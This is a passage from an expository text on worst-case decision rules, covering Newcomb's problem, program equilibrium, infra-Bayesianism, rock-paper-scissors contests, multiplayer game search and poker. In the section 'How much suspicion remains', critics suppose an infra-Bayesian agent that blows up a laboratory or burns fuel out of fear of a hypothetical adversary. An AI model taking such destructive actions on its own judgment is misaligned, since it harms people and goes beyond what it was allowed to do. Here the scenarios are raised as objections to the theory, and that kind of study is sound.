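Critics also object that the worst-case rule isn't cautious enough, because it covers only the moves that the decider has listed, and a clever enemy may find another. For example, a chess player may prepare for every legal reply and still lose to a rival who has read her notes.

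She could add a line to the table for "something I haven't thought of". If she gives it the same terrible payoff under every policy, the rule ranks all the policies equally. If she gives it different payoffs under different policies, her choice depends on numbers she has made up. Expected-utility maximisers have the same difficulty, and also need to make up a probability for that line.

Choosing an option whose result other people can't affect helps more. If hunting hare really yields 3 whatever the partner does, it yields 3 even if he does something the hunter never imagined. But she has to know this from how hare hunting works. Checking the two moves in the payoff table isn't enough, because the table leaves out the possibility that her partner can steal the hare.

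## Worst-case choice when others can predict you

A payoff table lists each player's possible moves, but it doesn't show what the players know about each other. If another agent can forecast the decider's choice, the forecast varies with the choice, and some outcomes in the table may never occur. The choice that the worst-case rule recommends then depends on whether the imagined opponent can produce those outcomes.

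### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A predictor offers you two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. The predictor has already forecast your choice, and put the million in only if it expected you to take the opaque box alone.

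| Your payoff | Million in the box | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory bases choice on an act's consequences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. It recommends taking both boxes, because your choice can't change what is already in the opaque box and the two together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque one alone. Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence about the prediction, so it recommends taking only the opaque box if the predictor is reliable. *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (2024) applies evidential reasoning to a version with stakes of $1 and $10. It starts with all four combinations of prediction and choice equally likely, then discards the two in which they differ. In the remaining cases, taking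 one box yields $10 and taking both yields $1.

With dollars as utility, the worst-case rule recommends taking both boxes if an adversary can fill or empty the box as it likes. Taking both guarantees $1,000, while taking one guarantees nothing. Randomising doesn't help, because the adversary leaves the box empty and you miss the $1,000 whenever you take one box.

Suppose instead that the adversary must predict your choice correctly with probability at least a, whichever choice you make. If you take one box, the adversary will err as often as allowed, so you are guaranteed an average of a × $1,000,000. If you take both, it will never err, and you get $1,000. Taking one box therefore guarantees a higher average when a exceeds 0.001.

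This threshold is so low that the rule recommends taking one box, which guarantees $10,000, even if the predictor is right only 1 per cent of the time. This is because the predictor's accuracy only has to be at least a, so the adversary can be right about 1 per cent of one-boxers and all two-boxers. If accuracy must be exactly a for everyone, taking both boxes yields $1,000 + (1 − a) × $1,000,000, and taking one is better only if a exceeds 0.5005. An expected-utility maximiser who treats the choice as evidence has the same threshold.

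A limit on the adversary that doesn't depend on your choice favours taking both boxes. If the adversary must fill the box at least 1 per cent of the time whatever you do, taking one box guarantees at least $10,000 on average, and taking both guarantees at least $11,000.

*The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* separates two questions that are easily confused here. One is how to score a prospect, such as a gamble, once you know its possible outcomes. The other is which prospect each option leads to. Expected utility and the worst-case rule are ways to score a prospect, while causal and evidential decision theory disagree about which prospect to score. In Newcomb's problem, a worst-case player can therefore hold the forecast fixed and take both boxes, or let it vary with the choice and take one.

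### Death in Damascus

Newcomb's predictor doesn't gain when you lose. *Decision Theories*, a 2012 series of posts by the pseudonymous writer orthonormal on the forum LessWrong, models it as a player rewarded for matching your choice. In Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced to decision theory in 1978, the predictor also wants to match your choice, but you die if it does.

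A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or ride to Aleppo, and Death will go to whichever city it has predicted he will choose. If he reasons causally, he keeps reversing his choice. Deciding on Aleppo gives him reason to think Death will be there and that he should stay in Damascus, but deciding to stay gives him the same reason to leave. The worst-case rule avoids these reversals, but if he can't randomise, it ranks the two cities equally because he may die in either.

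Tossing a coin gives him an even chance of surviving, provided Death can't predict the coin. Suppose survival is worth 1, death is worth 0, and riding reduces the total by 0.1. Staying guarantees 0 and riding guarantees −0.1, but the coin toss guarantees an average of 0.45, since he survives half the time and rides half the time.

If Death has probability r of learning in advance how the coin will land, the guarantee falls to 0.45 − 0.5r. Once r exceeds 0.9, the man should stay at home and avoid the ride. Death really is hostile in this case, so the man is right to assume the worst about Death's aims, but it is difficult to judge how much Death knows about the coin.

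Being hard to predict helps the man in Damascus but hurts someone facing Newcomb's problem. Nozick specified that the predictor leaves the box empty if it expects you to randomise. The second post in *Decision Theories* makes a similar point about computer programs. If your program will face a predictor that reads its code, you should make it easy to deduce that the program takes one box.

### Programs that read each other's code

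AXRP's episode 49 (2026), a podcast interview with the researcher Caspar Oesterheld, covers games in which the players are programs that can read each other's source code before they act. A program might cooperate if its opponent's code looks cooperative. It could also cooperate only if the fifth character of that code is an "a", though nobody would have a reason to submit such a program.

Suppose that two programs play a prisoner's dilemma.

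| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating guarantees a payoff of at least 0 and defecting guarantees at least 1, so a program that picks the action with the best worst case will defect. Against a conditional cooperator it then gets 1, when it would have got 3 by cooperating.

The simplest conditional cooperator compares the two programs' code and cooperates only if they are identical. *Decision Theories* calls such a program a CliqueBot. Two copies get 3 each, but a CliqueBot defects against a program that behaves identically but differs by one character.

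A more flexible program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two such programs will cooperate if they search for long enough, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. This follows from a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate. If S has a proof, each program will find it and cooperate, so S will be true. The programs can prove this conditional claim. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. The programs therefore find a proof of S and cooperate.

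The program that always defects follows the worst-case rule when the options are actions, but the person who writes the program chooses among whole programs. A program that cooperates only when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate never cooperates with a defector, provided its proofs are sound. It therefore guarantees a payoff of 1, just as always defecting does. No program can guarantee more, because the opponent can always defect, so the worst-case rule ranks the two programs equally.

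The cautious tie-breaker doesn't decide between the defector and the conditional cooperator either, because each does better than the other against some opponents. Against a program that always cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the conditional cooperator gets 3. To choose between them, a programmer needs some idea of which other programs have entered. If every other entrant always cooperates, always defects or cooperates conditionally, conditional cooperation earns more on average when conditional cooperators outnumber programs that always cooperate.

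### Playing safe unless something better can be proved

*Decision Theories* describes a hypothetical tournament in which programs meet in pairs to play various games. Each program can read its opponent's code and the code of the game, and has its own source of randomness, but it keeps no memory between rounds. The programmers want high payoffs and don't care about beating each other. Some opponents are test programs, such as one that always cooperates.

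The first proposal in the series is to play a Nash equilibrium policy in every game. A program that does this never cooperates with a defector in the prisoner's dilemma, and orthonormal considers it "a decent backup strategy". But it misses easy gains. In rock, paper, scissors, it plays each move a third of the time, so it only breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock. A program that reads this opponent's code can play paper and win every round. If a game has several equilibria, the equilibrium program also needs to settle on the same one as its opponent.

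In the next proposal, the program looks for a proof of what each of its own actions would earn, and plays the equilibrium policy only if it can't find one. This can lead it to choose the worse action. Suppose the program gets $1 for choosing a and $10 for choosing b. If it proves that it will choose a, it can also prove "if I choose b, I get $0", because in formal logic an if-statement with a false condition counts as true. It compares $1 with $0 and chooses a, as it had proved it would. The equilibrium policy gives no protection, because the program calculates that it has found something better. Readers of the series worked out how an opponent could include code that makes a program do this.

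The second post avoids the trap by having the program try to prove what its opponent will do, without assuming anything about its own choice. If the program finds a proof, it plays a best reply, and otherwise it plays the equilibrium policy. The post claims that no opponent can exploit this program, that is, push it below its worst equilibrium payoff while earning more than the opponent would in that equilibrium.

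This claim is too strong, as the following game shows.

| | Fair | Grab |
|---|---|---|
| **Invest** | 3, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Hold** | 2, 4 | 1, 3 |

Column does better with Fair whatever Row does, so the only equilibrium is Invest and Fair, which pays Row 3 and Column 2. But if Column submits a program that always plays Grab, Row's program deduces this and replies with Hold, so Row gets 1 and Column gets 3. Column gains by being predictable because Row's program adapts to its prediction.

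Row's program still gets Row's security level here, which is 1, because a best reply to a known action always gives at least the security level, as it does in equilibrium. But the program's backup policy doesn't guarantee that level. If the program can't work out that Column will play Grab, it plays Invest and gets 0. With the security policy as its backup, it would play Hold and get 1. So a program guarantees the security level in every game if it plays its security policy unless it can prove that another action is better against its opponent.

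In the prisoner's dilemma, such a program still always defects, because defecting is the best reply to anything it might prove about its opponent's move. To get a payoff of 3 from a conditional cooperator, it has to look for deals. It can search for a combination of actions that both players prefer to playing safe, check that the opponent will do its part against this program, and play safe if the check fails.

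### Which deal to accept

In the vote on a project leader described earlier, you get 10 if both players vote for Ann, 1 if both vote for Ben, and nothing if they disagree. Suppose the other player gets 1 for Ann and 10 for Ben. Each player can guarantee 10/11, so both do better by agreeing on either candidate than by playing safe.

If your program accepts any deal that beats its guarantee, another program can insist on Ben and leave you with 1. If your program insists on Ann, it gets 10 from an opponent who gives way. But if both programs insist on their favourites, they fall back on their security policies and average 10/11 each. The programmers are in effect playing Chicken. The worst-case rule can't settle whether to insist, because a hostile opponent can hold you to 10/11 either way.

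*Decision Theories* describes a program that refuses any result worse than its default equilibrium. In the game with Invest and Hold, this program would answer Grab with Invest, which leaves Row with 0 and Column with 1. If Column's programmer foresaw this, they would do better to submit a program that plays Fair. But if Column plays Grab regardless, Row gets 1 less every time it refuses.

A comment on the second post applies the idea to climate policy. Two parliaments each pass a law that sets how far their country will cut emissions for any given cut by the other. The countries then make the largest cuts consistent with both laws, and a country whose neighbour has passed no such law need not cut at all. An outcome is stable if neither country could gain by changing its law alone and the two couldn't both gain by changing their laws together. The commenter reports a proof that the stable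 outcomes are exactly those that both countries prefer to making no cuts and that can't be improved for one country without hurting the other. Some of these outcomes give one country nearly all the benefit, so the parliaments still have to bargain over which one to choose. With more than two countries, there may be no stable outcome.

### The infra-Bayesian rule

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed a more general theory of worst-case choice, which they call infra-Bayesianism. According to AXRP (2021), it is for agents whose environment may not fit any hypothesis they can consider, or may simulate what they will do and treat them accordingly. A computer can't hold an exact model of a world that contains other computers as powerful as itself, but it may still learn some facts about that world.

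An environment, in this theory, specifies the probability of each thing the agent might observe, given what the agent has done so far. A hypothesis is a set of environments. For example, the hypothesis "every second coin toss is fair" contains every environment in which those tosses are fair, whatever happens on the others. The agent assigns a probability wᵢ to each hypothesis Eᵢ, finds the lowest expected utility that a policy could have within each hypothesis, and averages these lowest values:

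$$\max_{p}\ \sum_i w_i\ \min_{e\in E_i} U(p,e)$$

This rule reduces to maxmin expected utility if there is only one hypothesis, and to ordinary expected utility if each hypothesis contains only one environment. The agent assumes the worst about whatever each hypothesis leaves unspecified, but weighs the hypotheses against each other by probability.

This helps with the disaster that left the plain worst-case rule unable to choose between A and B. In ordinary circumstances A yields 10 and B yields 1, and in the disaster both yield −100. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.95 to the hypothesis that circumstances are ordinary and 0.05 to the hypothesis that anything in the table could happen. A scores 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. B scores about −4 whether it yields −100 or −99 in the disaster, so the agent chooses A. A hypothesis under which every action leads to the same disaster lowers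 every score equally, so it doesn't affect the choice.

### Newcomb's problem with an infinite reward

Appel and Kosoy start their model of Newcomb's problem with a hypothesis that contains two environments. In one, the predictor has forecast that you will take one box, and in the other, that you will take both. Without a further rule, the minimising opponent would choose the second environment and you would take both boxes. Appel and Kosoy therefore add an imaginary rule that you get an infinite reward if you prove the forecast wrong.

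| Your payoff | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | infinite |
| **Take both** | infinite | $1,000 |

The minimising opponent now never chooses an environment in which the prediction is wrong. Taking one box guarantees $1,000,000 and taking both guarantees $1,000, so the agent takes one. The agent never expects to collect the infinite reward, which serves only to rule out the two cells that *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* discards by assuming that prediction and choice agree.

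The trick fails if you can toss a coin as part of your policy, because every toss would have some chance of contradicting the forecast, which would make its expected reward infinite. Appel and Kosoy therefore allow only policies that don't randomise. An agent can still consult a random number generator, but the generator is part of the environment and may be biased or predictable. In Death in Damascus, if the man gives probability w to Death being able to predict his coin, tossing it scores 0.45 − 0.5w, so he tosses it if w is below 0.9.

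*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* replaces the infinite reward with probabilities that can add up to less than 1. The agent minimises its expected loss, and the missing probability adds no loss. This gives an agent that faces the problem many times a finite version of the same incentive.

The approach has trouble when both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor puts the million in only if it expects you to leave the $1,000 behind when you see the million. You plan to do so, but in one environment the predictor wrongly expects you to take both boxes and leaves the large one empty. You never see the million, so you can't prove the forecast wrong, and the infinite reward doesn't rule this environment out. Your guarantee is therefore $1,000, the same as if you had planned to take both boxes.

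The problem disappears if the predictor has a small chance of filling the box by mistake. You would then sometimes see the million in the environment with the wrong forecast, and could contradict the forecast by leaving the $1,000.

Brittany Gelb's series of posts *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* states the general condition, called pseudocausality. Roughly, what happens to an agent must not depend on its plans for situations that never arise under its policy. Gelb states a theorem for agents that face the same Newcomb-type problem repeatedly. If the problem is pseudocausal and the agent cares enough about the distant future, a policy that is nearly optimal in the infra-Bayesian model is nearly optimal in the problem itself.

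Gelb's examples include counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin and asks you for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you $10,000 only if it forecast that you would pay on tails. A plan to pay is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average, and a plan to refuse is worth nothing. The worst case excludes wrong forecasts, because tails comes up half the time and would expose them, triggering the infinite reward. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore plans to pay.

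### Sticking to the plan

Once the coin has landed tails, paying $100 looks like a pure loss, so the agent also needs a way to learn from the toss without abandoning its plan. The MMEU agent who tossed her own coin to choose a side of a bet had the same problem when she then wanted to cancel.

Suppose the agent tosses her own coin to choose her bet, and the result is to bet 50 cents on heads, which pays $1.10 if the biased coin lands heads. An infra-Bayesian agent remembers the probability of that result in each environment, which is one half in both, and what she would have earned in each if her own coin had landed the other way. The table shows, in cents, how these amounts contribute to her average.

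| | Coin lands heads 40% of the time | Coin lands heads 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Her own coin had said tails** | 8 | −3 |
| **It said heads, and she keeps the bet** | −3 | 8 |
| **It said heads, and she cancels** | 0 | 0 |

If she keeps the bet, she averages 8 − 3 = 5 in either environment. If she cancels, her worst average is −3, so she keeps the bet, as she had planned. The plain MMEU agent considers only the bet she now holds, so she ignores the fact that a low chance of heads would have helped her if she had bet on tails.

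### What the agent can learn

An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't have to identify its environment exactly. The learning guarantee applies if its hypotheses are learnable, meaning that a single policy can eventually do about as well under any of them as if the agent had known from the start which one held. If the true environment belongs to one of these hypotheses, an agent that cares enough about the distant future will get, on average, at least roughly the utility that the best policy for that hypothesis can guarantee.

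Suppose that a win in repeated rock, paper, scissors counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and that one hypothesis is that the opponent plays rock at least 80 per cent of the time. If this hypothesis is true, always playing paper guarantees an average of at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per round. If the opponent always plays rock, the agent is still guaranteed only 0.6, but it will earn 1 per round by playing paper. An agent whose only hypothesis is that the opponent could do anything is guaranteed only 0.

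Not every hypothesis is learnable. An agent that has to guess repeated coin tosses can learn the coin's bias if an adversary sets it once at the start. If the adversary can change the bias before each toss, the agent can't learn anything about the next toss from the earlier ones. Learning may also be impossible if a single mistake can do permanent harm, because the agent might make that mistake while it is still learning about its environment.

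In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy proves a guarantee of this kind for an agent that repeatedly picks from several options, called arms. Each arm has a set of probability distributions over outcomes. In each round, the agent picks an arm and an adversary picks a distribution from that arm's set. The agent initially knows the general form of the sets but not the sets themselves. For certain forms, Kosoy gives an algorithm and an upper bound on its regret compared with always picking the arm with the best worst case. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests infra-Bayesian agents in computer experiments.

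According to a comment on *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, Savage's proposal to minimise regret works poorly for learning, though it might seem less pessimistic. When actions change the situation the agent will face later, keeping this kind of regret low against an adversary would take an impractical amount of data.

### How much suspicion remains

Critics have asked whether an infra-Bayesian agent would see enemies everywhere. One reader imagined an agent that understands most of physics but not one kind of particle. When someone analyses data about these particles on an insecure computer, the agent assumes that the data have turned the computer into a hostile superintelligence, and blows up the laboratory.

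Kosoy replies that the agent assumes the worst only about what its hypotheses leave open. Some of these hypotheses limit what the adversary can do, for example by capping the chance that a computer will behave in this way. If they have enough weight at the start, or gain it through experience, the agent can carry on normally. An agent that starts with a single hypothesis under which anything can happen would never learn to trust anyone, but Kosoy doesn't recommend this.

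This is a good reply to the objection that the agent must always plan for the worst thing imaginable. But the agent's behaviour still depends on how much weight it gives to the more alarming hypotheses, and the theory leaves that choice to the designer. It also depends on how much is at stake, as another objection shows.

Suppose an adversary needs energy to do harm. An agent that fears this adversary has a reason to burn fuel so that the adversary can't use it. Say that leaving the fuel alone is worth 1 in ordinary circumstances and 0 under the hostile hypothesis, while burning it is worth 0 in ordinary circumstances and 0.5 under the hostile hypothesis. If the hostile hypothesis has probability w, leaving the fuel scores 1 − w and burning it scores 0.5w, so the agent burns it only if w is above 2/3. But if burning the fuel would prevent a harm of 1,000 under the hostile hypothesis, the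 agent burns it once w exceeds about 0.1 per cent. An expected-utility maximiser with the same probabilities and payoffs would do the same. The infra-Bayesian agent is more exposed to this problem because it scores each hypothesis by the worst environment in it, so a single vague hypothesis is enough to make it account for a very damaging adversary.

Kosoy's reply doesn't help with the monotonicity principle, a restriction that comes with a later version of the theory in which the agent is part of the physical world. The principle means that the agent can never prefer that a computation not run. If experiences are computations, the agent can't regard any experience, however painful, as worse than no experience. Many people would reject this conclusion. Learning can't remove the restriction, because it applies to what the agent can value.

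Another objection is that ordinary Bayesian agents might do just as well. In a discussion of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, a reader pointed out that the examples compared infra-Bayesianism with Bayesian agents who use causal decision theory. A Bayesian could instead choose a whole policy in advance, taking into account how predictors will respond to it. Such an agent would also take one box in Newcomb's problem and pay in counterfactual mugging, without assuming the worst about anything. The reply was that infra-Bayesianism mainly helps when the true environment is too complicated to be among the agent's hypotheses. A Bayesian whose hypotheses are all false has no general guarantee of doing well, while an infra-Bayesian needs only one hypothesis that describes part of the environment correctly.

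## Computer experiments with worst-case players

Programs can play each other thousands of times under fixed rules, so researchers can measure how much a worst-case player gives up and how much it avoids losing. In these experiments, the result depends mainly on how many weak opponents there are, how much computation it takes to search ahead, and how accurate the less suspicious player's forecasts are.

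### Rock, paper, scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, if a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, the worst-case policy is to choose each move at random with equal probability, which earns 0 on average against any opponent. Against an opponent who plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, always choosing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. That averages 0.25 points a round, or 250 points over 1,000 rounds, while the worst-case policy still averages 0.

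In 1999, Darse Billings of the University of Alberta organised a contest for programs that play this game, also known as RoShamBo. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds, and programs had access to all earlier moves in the match but not to the opponent's identity. In *RoShamBo Programming Competition* (1999), Billings told programmers not to enter the uniform player, because it was "guaranteed to finish in the middle of the pack". He had warned them that the field would include weak programs, which the uniform player can't take points from. He ran a uniform program himself, and it did finish in the middle, according to Bozsolik's *Opponent Modelling in RoShamBo*.

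One program wins what another loses, so the average score in such a tournament is always 0, and the uniform player's expected score is also 0. Its rank depends on how the other scores are spread around 0. Suppose there are ten entrants, one of which always plays rock. If eight others exploit this and draw with each other, each of them gets about 1,000 points and the uniform player comes ninth. If the field instead has one excellent predictor that wins 100 points from each of eight mediocre programs, the predictor gets 800, the mediocre programs get −100 each, and the uniform player comes second. The uniform player therefore ranks lower when a few entrants are very weak and higher when a few are very strong.

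Counting matches won instead of points doesn't help the uniform random player much. Bédard-Couture and Kharma, in *Playing Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors with an Evolutionary Algorithm*, report that the 1999 contest also ranked programs by matches won, counting a final score between −50 and 50 as a tie. Luck moves a uniform player's score by about 26 points in a typical match, so it ties about 95 per cent of the time. RPSContest, a later contest site, has no such margin for ties. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, a random program wins about half its matches there and ranks near the middle, while the top entries win 80 to 90 per cent.

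### A benchmark with 43 opponents

Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, collected 43 programs from these early contests, 18 of them simple ones that the organiser had supplied. They ran 1,000 matches between each pair of programs and recorded each program's average score per match and its average loss to whichever program in the collection did best against it. They also tested several programs that learn.

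| Program | Average score per match | Average loss to its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg (winner in 2000) | 288 | 4 |
| PopRL (trained on these opponents) | 258 | 11 |
| Iocaine Powder (winner in 1999) | 255 | 5 |
| Chinchilla 70B (a 2022 language model) | 201 | 46 |
| Best regret-minimising learner | 165 | 16 |
| Uniform | 0 | 1 |
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |

Of the 43 programs, 26 have a higher average score than the uniform player. Lanctot and colleagues rank programs by the average score minus the worst loss, which puts the uniform player 17th. They chose to weight the two numbers equally, but the top of the table hardly depends on that choice. The uniform player would overtake Greenberg only if the worst loss counted more than 100 times as much as the average score.

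The second column covers only opponents that someone has written, whereas the worst-case rule considers every possible opponent, so the column does not show that Greenberg is almost as safe as uniform play. One program in the collection takes its moves from the digits of pi. Its worst opponent beat it by only 81 points on average, but anyone who guessed this would win all 1,000 rounds. Bozsolik notes that Iocaine Powder does not disguise how it plays, so a program written to beat it would probably succeed. Lanctot and colleagues trained learning programs against each of the 43 programs and found larger losses, averaging 420 points instead of 316.

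Even the uniform player's guarantee holds only if nobody can predict its random numbers. Before the 1999 contest, the programmer Tim Dierks sent in a program that worked out the state of the random number generator and won every round against the uniform player. Billings declared it the winner of an unofficial class and kept it out of the real event.

The results also show that a player can do much worse by giving up uniform play. Sixteen of the 43 programs scored lower on average than the uniform player. One learning program, which could remember only the previous round and had trained against a copy of itself, averaged −531 because its opponents could predict it more easily than it could predict them.

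### How the best programs limited their losses

The most successful programs try to predict their opponents, but many go back to playing at random when this fails. Dan Egnor's Iocaine Powder is the best-known example. It won all 25 tournaments in the open competition, according to a contest report quoted by Boing Boing (2002).

Suppose Iocaine Powder forecasts that the opponent will play rock. Paper would win, but an opponent who expects paper will play scissors, so rock might be better. An opponent who expects rock will play paper, so scissors might be better. The next step leads back to paper. The program considers these three replies, and three more that assume the opponent is forecasting Iocaine Powder's moves by the same method. It records how well each would have done so far and uses the one with the best record. As Bozsolik explains, one of its forecasting methods is to guess at random.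 If an opponent beats all the other methods, random guessing ends up with the best record and Iocaine Powder plays at random.

Other programs have simpler safeguards. One of the organiser's programs looks for patterns in how the opponent changes moves, but plays at random for the rest of the match once it has lost about 4 per cent. In the benchmark, it averaged 121 points per match and lost an average of 59 to its toughest opponent. Bédard-Couture and Kharma's program plays at random for the first hundred rounds, and afterwards whenever its forecasts have been poor.

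A more principled way to get both safety and profit is to keep regret low, which means scoring nearly as well as the best fixed move would have. In any match, the totals a player would have scored by always playing rock, always playing paper and always playing scissors add up to 0, because each of the opponent's moves beats one of these, loses to another and ties with the third. The best of the three totals is therefore at least 0, so a player with low regret can't fall far below 0, the security level. If the opponent plays rock half the time, the same player will earn nearly 0.25 a round. The algorithms that achieve this don't need to forecast the opponent's moves, but they lose some points while learning, and this loss shrinks as a share of the match only if the match is long.

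Lanctot and colleagues tried four such algorithms. When the algorithms considered only the three fixed moves, they averaged 48 to 67 points a match and lost 22 to 35 points against their worst opponents. Adding six simple rules, such as playing whatever beats the opponent's last move, raised the average to 157–165 points and reduced the worst loss to 16–24. A learner designed to approach an equilibrium scored close to 0, much like the uniform player, and lost 20 to 40 points against its worst opponent.

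How much a program can gain also depends on whether it has trained against its opponents. One learner that had trained against all 43 programs averaged about 220 points against them. When it trained on 33 and then played the other ten, it averaged only 120 to 130. That is still a large gain, but many of the weak programs in this collection are easy to predict, and the gain would be smaller in a field with fewer of them.

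### Three or more players

Programs that play board games with several players usually search a tree of possible moves. They can't search to the end of the game, so they stop after some number of moves and estimate each player's score from the position. To choose a move, the program also needs to assume something about what the other players will do.

In the maxⁿ algorithm, which Luckhardt and Irani published in 1986, each player chooses the move that leads to their own highest score. In paranoid search, which Nathan Sturtevant and Richard Korf described in 2000, the program maximises its own score and assumes that everyone else tries to minimise it. This applies the worst-case rule to a coalition of opponents. The table gives an example in which you, Bea and Carl share 12 points.

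| Your move | Bea's reply | You | Bea | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | First | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| **Left** | Second | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| **Right** | Any | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Maxⁿ assumes Bea would answer Left with her second reply, because it gives her 5 points instead of 2. Left is then worth 6 to you, so you should play it. Paranoid search assumes she would give up 3 points of her own to hold you to 1, so you should play Right.

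Maxⁿ makes the more plausible assumption about Bea, but it takes more computation. Suppose the program has already found that Right is worth 3 to you, and Bea's first reply to Left gives you 1. Paranoid search can reject Left immediately, because a hostile Bea would leave you with 1 or less. Maxⁿ has to keep looking, since Bea may have a reply that is better for both of you, as she does here. It can skip replies only in special cases. For example, if Bea could get 10 of the 12 points after Left, at most 2 would remain for you, so the program could reject Left without looking further.

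The saving can be large. To establish what you can guarantee, paranoid search has to consider every move by your opponents but, if it happens to look at the best moves first, only one move of yours at each turn. It must also check that your opponents can hold you to that amount, which takes one move of theirs for each of yours and is less work with three or more players. If there are n players with b moves each, looking d moves ahead therefore takes roughly

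$$b^{\,d(n-1)/n}$$

positions at best, compared with $b^d$ without skipping anything. With three players, the program can look up to one and a half times as far ahead for the same effort. With four players it can look only a third further.

Sturtevant compared the two algorithms in *A Comparison of Algorithms for Multi-player Games* (2002). Paranoid search beat maxⁿ by a wide margin in Chinese checkers and by a smaller one in the card game Hearts, and the two were about even in Spades. Paranoid search won despite its false assumption that the opponents were conspiring, probably because seeing further ahead mattered more than predicting their motives correctly.

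*Best Reply Search for Multiplayer Games* (Maarten Schadd and Mark Winands, 2011) took this idea further. It allows the opponents only one move between them before the program's next turn. The program assumes that one opponent will make the move that hurts it most and the others will pass. The next table shows how far ahead each method can look by searching a million positions when each of three players has ten moves to choose from.

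| Method | Positions needed to cover k of your turns | Turns covered |
|---|---|---|
| Maxⁿ, skipping nothing | $10^{3k}$ | 2 |
| Paranoid search, at best | about $10^{2k}$ | 3 |
| Best-Reply Search, at best | about $20^{k}$ | 4 |

Best-Reply Search is less pessimistic than paranoid search because the opponents can't combine their moves against you, but it may consider positions that couldn't occur in the real game. This makes it unsuitable for card games in which everybody has to play a card to each trick. In Schadd and Winands's experiments, it beat maxⁿ in the board games Chinese checkers, Focus and Rolit. It also beat paranoid search in Chinese checkers and Focus, and did about as well as it in Rolit.

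These results depend on the search method. Pim Nijssen and Winands later built the same three assumptions into Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of moves by playing out many games partly at random. In *Search Policies in Multi-Player Games* (2013), they found that the maxⁿ assumption did best overall. Monte Carlo search doesn't rely on skipping replies in the same way, so paranoid search loses most of its advantage, while its assumption about the opponents remains less realistic.

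Searching deeper can also make the paranoid assumption less useful. Two players who coordinate can often beat a third, so a paranoid program that searched to the end of the game might find that every move loses. It would then have no reason to prefer one move over another, like the decider in the earlier example whose opponent can always cause the same disaster.

### Poker

Uniform random play only breaks even on average in rock, paper, scissors because no move is a mistake against it. In poker, however, a player who folds a hand that was certain to win loses money even to an opponent who ignores how she plays. Two-player poker is zero-sum, so an equilibrium policy is also a worst-case policy, and it can make a good profit from ordinary errors.

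In January 2017, Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals. It aimed to approximate an equilibrium and did not try to exploit their individual habits, yet it won by about 15 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hundred hands, a very large margin between strong players.

A program that adapts to a weak opponent can win more, but it risks losing more if its forecast is wrong. Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling proposed a compromise called the restricted Nash response in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007). The program builds a model of how the opponent plays, then solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability w and can otherwise do anything. If w is 0, the solution is an ordinary equilibrium policy, and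 if w is 1, it is a best reply to the model. This resembles the rule described earlier that gives some probability to the other player being hostile.

Rock, paper, scissors illustrates the compromise. Suppose a player models the opponent as playing rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

| Weight w on the model | Policy | Average gain if the model is right | Average loss in the worst case |
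|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Uniform | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The middle policy gets two thirds of the possible gain while risking only a third as much as always playing paper. Like any restricted Nash response, it does at least as well against the model as every other policy that risks no more.

Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player Texas hold'em against a range of other programs. Exact best replies won heavily against the opponents they were designed for but could do badly against others. Restricted Nash responses still took advantage of the suspected weakness and were much harder to exploit. When a program could choose among several prepared policies during play, it did far better with restricted Nash responses than with plain best replies. However, the researchers had good models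 of their opponents. A model built from a few hands is less reliable, and Johanson and Bowling later let the weight vary with how often they had seen the opponent face each decision.

A player who uses a restricted Nash response accepts a possible loss in return for a gain. Sam Ganzfried and Sandholm asked whether a player can exploit opponents while keeping an expected total at least as high as the worst-case policy guarantees. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2012) shows that this is possible in some repeated games but not in others.

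The player can risk only what the opponent has already lost through mistakes. Suppose we add a fourth move to rock, paper, scissors that loses to the other three. If the opponent plays it against your uniform policy, you gain 1 for certain. You can then play paper in the next round, because even if you lose, you will have broken even over the two rounds. Ganzfried and Sandholm call such mistakes gifts. A round won by luck doesn't count as a gift. If you play uniformly and your rock happens to meet scissors, your opponent has made no mistake. If you then risked that point on a prediction of the next move, a clever enough opponent could bring your expected total below 0.

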